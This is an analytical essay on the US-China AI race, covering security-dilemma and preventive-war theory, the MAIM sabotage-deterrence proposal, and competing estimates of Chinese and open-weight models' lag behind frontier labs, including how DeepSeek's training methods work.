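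AI does badly on the second condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI systems often work the same way. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a hacking tool, so Washington cannot keep them from China's army without also keeping them from Chinese companies. Beijing then has reason to see a military precaution as an attack on its economy. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Developers can quickly repair software they update often, such as web browsers, but operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unfixed for years.

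Jervis adds that governments often fail to see how threatening they look. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of guilt. American officials who believe that their chip controls threaten only China's military could read Chinese protests the same way.

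But Jervis also describes the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances. Their policy "helped destroy Europe". His theory explains how two satisfied states can end up in conflict, but it does not show that China is satisfied.

### Why a declining power may act early

A second theory, from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), builds on James Fearon's work to explain why a state that expects to weaken might fight now, even if both sides know everything about each other.

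Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, so the declining state can expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 a year, if it fights now. If the declining state waits, the rising state will be stronger next year and can then demand as much as it would expect to win by fighting.

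| Rising state's chance of winning next year | What it can then demand | What the declining state keeps by waiting | What the declining state expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| 55 per cent | 44 | 56 | 56 |
| 60 per cent | 48 | 52 | 56 |

In the last row the declining state does better by fighting. In general, if Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys, the declining state fights when Δ × (1 − d) exceeds d. If war destroys a fifth, the declining state fights only when the increase exceeds 25 percentage points. The formula assumes that the states care about later years almost as much as the present one, so one generous concession now cannot make up for a worse share in every later year.

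A permanent split of 60 to 40 would leave both states better off than a war, from which the rising state expects only 24 today. But in a year the rising state could demand 48, and nobody could make it stay at 40. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* says that both states would like a guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

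Powell's result depends on the speed of the change as well as its size. If the same 30-point shift took ten years, at three points a year, the declining state would never have a good enough reason to fight. The theory predicts more alarm over a lag that falls from 12 months to three in one year than over a lag that has been three months for a decade. The earlier argument that a short lag lowers the stakes was based only on the lag's length.

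War between nuclear powers would also destroy far more than a fifth of what they were fighting over. If it destroyed half, the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by more than 100 points to justify attacking early, which is impossible. On these assumptions, a shrinking AI lead gives Washington no reason for war. It could still justify less destructive measures. If acting early destroyed only 5 per cent, an increase of about six points would be enough. This suggests that a worried leader will turn first to export controls, sanctions and covert sabotage. The comparison is loose, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, whereas a country that loses access to foreign chips can build its own.

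It also matters which state is declining. A state that can only copy its rival will catch up but not pull ahead, so Washington has most to fear if it expects China to keep gaining after parity. If American AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, China would be the declining power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because neither side could make a binding promise. Because a rival's progress in AI is hard to measure, Washington and Beijing could each believe it was losing ground.

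### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most extreme reaction short of open war would be to wreck the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

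Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting it build an AI strong enough to dominate everyone, or one that might escape control. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. They believe the major powers are already in this situation. A state that expects such an attack has little reason to try for a monopoly, so the result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

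To keep the stalemate stable, they propose that governments tell each other which acts would provoke which responses, and improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles. Governments should also build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They should agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, because a state that seemed to be protecting its project from attack would frighten the others. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the American "Manhattan Project" for AI that the USCC recommended in 2024. Satellites could easily spot it, and they do not expect China to wait for it to succeed.

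A narrow gap could make these threats of sabotage more stabilising. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A close follower has engineers who know what a frontier training run looks like, which helps them recognise a rival's. If it also has large data centres, it has something to lose from retaliation. A short lag also weakens the motive for sabotage, as in the earlier example.

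A narrow gap leaves states less time to think. Everyone knows which project to watch when the leader is two years ahead, but two countries that are both close to a dangerous capability may each have only weeks to decide whether the other's new training run is for a routine product or a bid for dominance. Rapid copying also weakens the threat to bomb a data centre, because bombing cannot erase methods or weights that have already spread.

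Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in secret sabotage because training runs often go wrong on their own, which gives an attacker cover. But a state cannot easily deter an attack that it cannot trace, and a company whose run failed by chance might blame a foreign government. Defending AI facilities can be as unsettling as attacking them. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests hardening and hiding the facilities so that attacks seem pointless, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce similar measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if better security made cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless, states would be left with only the threat of missiles.

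*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes as precedents for sabotage. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States. A closer parallel is the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to cripple China's nuclear programme, which ended without an attack.

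In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons why governments might hold back from attacking a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger of an attack would grow if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

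### Is China racing?

An escalatory spiral needs two participants, and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that both the United States and China have been taking part. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe the story while others may be exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

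They also find that China does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. But they fear that it may feel forced to try if the American story takes hold, in which case the belief in a race would have helped to cause one.

This criticism is stronger against claims about China's aims than against concern over its progress. Chinese companies can match American models without any state plan to build superintelligence, and a government with such a plan might keep it secret. American behaviour doesn't fit a determined race very well either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. We would expect a government caught in a simple spiral of escalation to have tightened them as the gap closed.

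### Where the three views part

Those who fear escalation agree with Anthropic that a close contest is tense, but they think its remedy would increase the tension, because controls strong enough to widen the gap would also be Beijing's strongest evidence that Washington meant to keep China down. Jervis's theory supports Anthropic's hope that a wide margin lets the leader stay calm, but he also warns that a state that is safe because it is much stronger than the rest can use that safety to exploit them.

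The remedy proposed by the escalation view may not work. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. That could calm a rival who had misread American intentions. But if Powell is right, Chinese restraint today would not reassure Washington if it expected China to be stronger tomorrow, and American restraint would fail to reassure Beijing for the same reason.

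The three views disagree on six questions that evidence could help to settle.

1. How short is the lag? Anyone who finds rapid catch-up reassuring needs it to be too short to exploit. For the escalation view, the speed at which it is shrinking matters as well.
2. Will compute or secrecy lengthen it? Anthropic's plan depends on this. If neither can, controls would create hostility and gain little time.
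3. Has catch-up alarmed the leader? A short lag should have a calming effect if governments act on the value of a lead. The other two views predict alarm.
4. Has that alarm driven the controls? If Washington would have imposed them anyway, because of China's military or for commercial reasons, an important link in the spiral is missing.
5. Do near-equals race harder? Anthropic says yes, and expects them to neglect safety. Escalation between governments could happen even if their companies remained careful.
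6. Can near-equals agree to slow down? *Before parity* and Anthropic give opposite answers. In Powell's model, a deal fails if one side expects the other to grow much stronger and then break it.

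## How close the followers have come since 2024

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in July 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about five months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought K3 had overturned the usual belief in a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, concluded that the gap was still four to five months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts choose and how they count the time.

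### Looking back and looking forward

A lag can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score.

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score, and three of its entries show that the lag depends on whether it is measured back from the follower's release or forward from the leader's. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scores 153.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to score at least as high as K2.6, so the lag measured back from K2.6 was five months. K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, so the lag measured forward from GPT-5 was almost eight and a half months.

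A government deciding whether a lead is worth paying for needs to know the forward-looking lag (L in the crash-programme example), which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can measure this until the follower gets there, so almost all published estimates instead measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

Even a backward-looking lag depends on the dates used to measure it. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports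 that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting to that date gives 52 days.

### How the main estimates work

Using its index of AI capability, Epoch AI found that American companies had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a lag of between four and 14 months. For each test in the index, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 per cent and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best predicts all of its results, which lets it compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

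Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. On hacking tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on these tests in October 2026, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

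Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Scores on its main index are hard to compare over time because the tests change. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026, and its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, scored only 55 in October on a different set of tests. Raschka therefore used a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed to keep a constant scale.

In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured the lag between closed and open-weight models separately on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements. The lag was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months on the eight with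 private ones.

The gap measured on private benchmarks may be overstated. OpenAI paid for one of these benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised its models' scores. Testers also often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from leaking, and a faulty set-up there could lower those models' scores. But Ihle and colleagues suspect the gap in real work is even larger, since developers tend to train on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks.

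### From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which scored models on the tests that mattered most in each period. V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then seven months old, scored 95.5. But OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models with o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024.

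DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. Raschka gives this as R1's lag, and Ihle and colleagues count the same interval because R1 crossed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview. But Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview on their combined score, and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

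Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed on 6 November 2025. In its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, almost seven months earlier. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had already scored 145.3 in July, 100 days after o3. The lag on this index doubled in less than four months because the best Chinese score barely moved.

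DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported results level with those of American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese product, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

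Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability and Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' main index, just behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. By scaling01's calculation, this put K3 about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on scaling01's estimate of K3's score from early results.

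K3 did worse at hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026) had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the best American models produced attacks that could run arbitrary code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 produced none.

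In October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on Artificial Analysis' main index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1. Its hacking performance relative to other models may be a poor guide to its general ability, because Moonshot says it deliberately removed hacking material from the training data (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

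### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's results for V4 Pro depend heavily on the test. These are the percentages of tasks that three models solved on six of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | Subject | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
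| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |

Developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by training it on similar tasks or by failing to remove the test's questions from its training data. The clearest sign of this comes from the two software tests, where V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 34 behind on the private one. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

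Training for the test cannot explain all of this, though. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate strong models, so the gaps on them would be small even if nobody had trained for them. V4 Pro was also furthest behind on the hacking test, even though that test is public.

How close K3 appears also depends on which subjects an index covers. In July 2026, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis' main index, according to scaling01, and K3 was strong at both. Epoch AI's index also includes advanced mathematics, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

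The estimates also cover different groups of models. Open-weight models are not all Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the leading one in July 2024, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one in December 2026, was six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, so not all Chinese models are open-weight. Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and got nearly the same results for the period since Llama 3.1, but before that the Chinese models were notably further behind.

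Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Is the gap closing?

Chinese developers narrowed the gap a lot before 2025. The 14-month maximum gap on Epoch AI's index and the wider Chinese gap before Llama 3.1 both suggest this, and R1 brought them within about four months of OpenAI. The measures give different results for the period since.

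| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index for comparisons over time, by Raschka's count | 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 64 days (K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Narrowing |
| Tests typical of each period, by Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (R1 update, May 2025) | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6, April 2026) | Narrowing |
| CAISI's tests | 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Narrowing |
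| Epoch AI's index, open-weight models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Roughly steady |
| Thresholds on 17 benchmarks, by Ihle and colleagues | Smallest around R1 (January 2025) | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones (2026) | Widening |

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is weaker than the count of three rows out of five suggests. Raschka's series shows a steady decline only if it starts with R1, because Llama 3.1 was just 71 days behind in 2024. CAISI's two figures are only two months apart. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match the first important closed model of each period, and by then the leaders have released better models. But the evidence that the gap is widening is out of date, because Ihle and colleagues published before K3 and K3.1 Pro came out.

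Since January 2025, Chinese models have probably been catching up on coding and agent tasks, while on broader tests the lag has stayed at roughly four to eight months. The lag has not shortened by more than four months on any measure in the table. The fear of decline that Powell describes depends on how fast the balance is changing, so the much steeper fall in the lag that Graylin reports would be more alarming. However, his figures fit only the measures most favourable to China.

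A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 213 days in the years up to 2024. A follower three months behind used to be less than one release behind and is now almost two behind.

The forward-looking lag may also be longer than any of these figures. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161, well above K3's 155.5. If the general Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. If Moonshot kept to its own faster trend, it would get there in late December, about eight and a half months after Mythos.

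Moonshot may have passed Mythos sooner. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matched on Raschka's measure, scores 166 on Epoch AI's index. If K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on that index too, it passed Mythos in October, after six and a half months. The match may not have held, though, since K3's near-tie with the leaders on Artificial Analysis' index did not carry over to Epoch AI's.

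Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos in hacking "have now arrived". They wrote this for Anthropic in September, five months after the company announced Mythos. Anthropic wants stricter rules for such models, so it has an interest in the claim. Barry puts GLM-5.3's lag slightly higher, at six to seven months.

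With the earlier example's invented figures, a crash programme pays for itself if the lag is longer than ten months. Every backward-looking estimate for 2026 puts the lag at ten months or less, and Raschka's puts it far below that. The forecast for Mythos, at 11 months, is just above the threshold. So, depending on which estimate it used, a government comparing the same two countries in the same year could decide that rushing was pointless or that it was just worth the money.

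## Shared ideas and scarce computing power

On broad tests, Chinese developers have stayed within about four to eight months of the leaders while using far fewer chips. Training a model takes both ideas and chips, so whether export controls can lengthen that lag depends on which one followers run short of first.

### From o1 to R1

When a company demonstrates a new capability, its rivals learn that it is possible, even if the method stays secret. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab has succeeded, the others stop wondering whether the work is worth funding and try to repeat it. One of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's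 90, and used about half as much compute.

OpenAI sent the same kind of signal in September 2024 with o1-preview. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it published no recipe and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. It moved that fast partly because it already had the main technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had published before o1-preview came out.

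Reinforcement learning has to assign credit to each attempt at a task. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score, and then makes answers that beat the prediction more likely. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that GRPO removes the second network, which saves a great deal of memory and computation. The model answers the same question 16 times, and each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

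Suppose four of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answers. If only one answer is right, its credit rises to 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

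A lab therefore needs a model that already solves some hard problems before GRPO is of much use. DeepSeek had one in the base version of V3. It gave that model hard questions with checkable answers, rewarded it for correct results in the required format, and showed it no examples of human reasoning. During 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempted answers, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The output of this experimental version, R1-Zero, mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

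DeepSeek's other well-known technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A model refers back to the earlier text as it writes an answer, so the chips store numbers for every earlier fragment to avoid repeating calculations. This store grows as the text gets longer. Multi-head latent attention compresses each fragment's numbers into a much shorter list and expands them again when the model needs them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the saving at up to 93.3 per cent, which would let a chip hold the stored numbers for about 15 conversations instead of one. The saving matters more now than when models gave short answers, because reasoning models write thousands of words per question and reinforcement learning makes them do it millions of times.

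DeepSeek released R1's weights and described the training down to the learning rate. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of its report also described two approaches that had failed. Rivals can therefore avoid repeating them.

Published methods may not account for all of R1's success. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such material at the end of pretraining.

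### Ideas also flow towards the leaders

DeepSeek's GRPO is a simplified form of PPO, which OpenAI researchers devised in 2017. Its V3 model is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced the same year. DeepSeek built on work that the leaders had published, and they can build on its published work too.

Before the end of 2025, an American company with far more compute than DeepSeek was improving on GRPO, DeepSeek's training method. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google Cloud and the University of California, Los Angeles, appeared nine months after R1. It surveys many refinements to GRPO that other groups had already made. Dr. GRPO, for instance, drops the division by the standard deviation because it biased the training, and DAPO throws out questions that the model never gets right. The paper then proposes its own way of learning from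 such questions.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this ends up in the leaders' products, because the leaders no longer publish their training methods. They also copy each other, perhaps faster than Chinese companies can. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of its announcement.

Openness therefore has a drawback for a follower. If the follower invents a way to halve its training costs and publishes the method, a leader with ten times the chips can halve its own costs too. A follower that wanted to overtake the leader, rather than keep up, would have a good reason to stop publishing.

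### Who still publishes

A few companies have moved towards keeping their best models closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was "the path forward", but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next generation of models private and to offer open versions "eventually", according to Epoch AI. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Epoch AI saw signs that it was leaning further towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model and gave DeepSeek's success as one reason. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were still publishing the weights of their strongest released models in 2026.

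The Chinese government could stop them, but in the second half of 2026 it seemed undecided. On 8 July The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern over American models such as Mythos. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that phrase. It goes back to a Chinese plan of 2017, and Xi went on to talk about keeping AI secure and controllable.

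Webster thinks Beijing has tolerated open releases because they bring foreign users, investment and goodwill, and undercut expensive American products. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, since the state already watches domestic networks closely and the largest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. When he wrote in August, British and American testers had found the top Chinese models well behind in hacking. A month later, Anthropic's staff argued that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos, so Beijing may already have less reason to tolerate open releases.

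In October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Officials cited the "risk of losing control" over technologies as one reason and said the change was not aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). An account affiliated with state television said the controls would cover large models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten for capability, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold.

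The draft is milder than the thresholds suggest. Open-source technology would get an automatic licence, anything already public would be exempt, and selling access to a model hosted on the company's own servers would not count as an export. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for overseas and open-source release by late October. Ideas are still moving into and out of China for now, but registration would give Beijing a list of who is releasing what, and officials could later make the automatic licences discretionary.

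### Ten times less compute

Chips do not spread the way ideas do. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis lists three ways a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could still compete. It could invent better methods faster than they do, reproduce their methods, or use their models, mainly by training on the outputs. Only the first could take a follower past the leader.

All three depend on a method helping the lab with less compute more than the lab with more. Otherwise, the gap doesn't narrow. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and a method that doubles efficiency counts as doubling compute.

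| What changes | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Both adopt a new method that doubles efficiency | 200 | 20 | 10 times |
| The follower copies a doubling that the leader already had | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Both adopt a method that triples the efficiency of large runs but only doubles that of small ones | 300 | 20 | 15 times |

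Epoch AI doubts that algorithmic innovation favours labs with little computing power. Researchers at these labs are inventive, as GRPO and multi-head latent attention show, but they need compute to test their ideas, especially to see whether they still work at large scale. Some of the best ideas, including the Transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, as in the last row. OpenAI and Google produced most of the notable advances, including reasoning models.

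Reproduction should help followers more, because they have more left to copy. But even if a follower learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have had to run many experiments of their own. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That gain is useful but hardly makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

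Epoch AI thinks the third way, training on a rival's outputs, is the most promising, and guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold. It concludes that the three together probably do not make up for a tenfold gap, but notes that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models could change the result.

Epoch AI's conclusion fits the lags measured since 2024 fairly well. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, a follower with 1/R as much will reach a given level about 12 × log R / log g months later. If g is ten, a tenfold gap means a lag of 12 months, and a threefold gap means just under six. The observed lag of four to eight months would correspond to a gap of only two to five times. On these assumptions, copying and ingenuity have made up for a good part of the missing compute, but not all of it. The growth rate is invented,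 and the tenfold figure comes from comparing Anthropic with two companies that are not China's richest, so the result only shows that Epoch AI's conclusion is compatible with the test scores.

Under the formula, a steady gap in compute also produces a steady lag. Epoch AI guessed in April that the overall compute gap had not changed much, and thought this explained why the capability gap hadn't either. It expected little narrowing over the next two or three years. American companies were building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and a weak domestic chip industry held Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, said the gap might be widening. Like Anthropic, Epoch AI thought using AI for research could extend the leaders' advantage, even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

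Three months later Moonshot released K3, which came third in Moonshot's own comparison. K3 was closer to the top than Epoch AI's tone had suggested, but it did not refute Epoch AI because it did not take the lead.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that ideas can replace compute is the cost of training DeepSeek's V3, about $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by a rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

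The report says in the same passage that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure is a notional rent for the hours used, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff. It was published before R1, so it doesn't include R1's reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's experiments may have cost several times as much as its training run. If the run's share of the company's research compute was between Z.ai's 12 per cent and MiniMax's 23 per cent, DeepSeek's total spending on research compute would be $24 million to $46 million. That is still far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, although OpenAI was working on many more products.

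V3 cost about as much to train as would be expected for a model of its size and design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3, adjusting for the fact that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters process any one fragment of text. The resulting estimate was 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. But these formulas do not predict how good a model will be, so V3 may still have been unusually capable for its price.

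Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training took 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1. Only the R1 figure is well founded. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little computing power for post-training. If the guess is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth as much computing power four months later, which would be impressive. But some of that saving came from going second, because OpenAI had already found that long reasoning was worth training for.

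### Where Chinese labs get their chips

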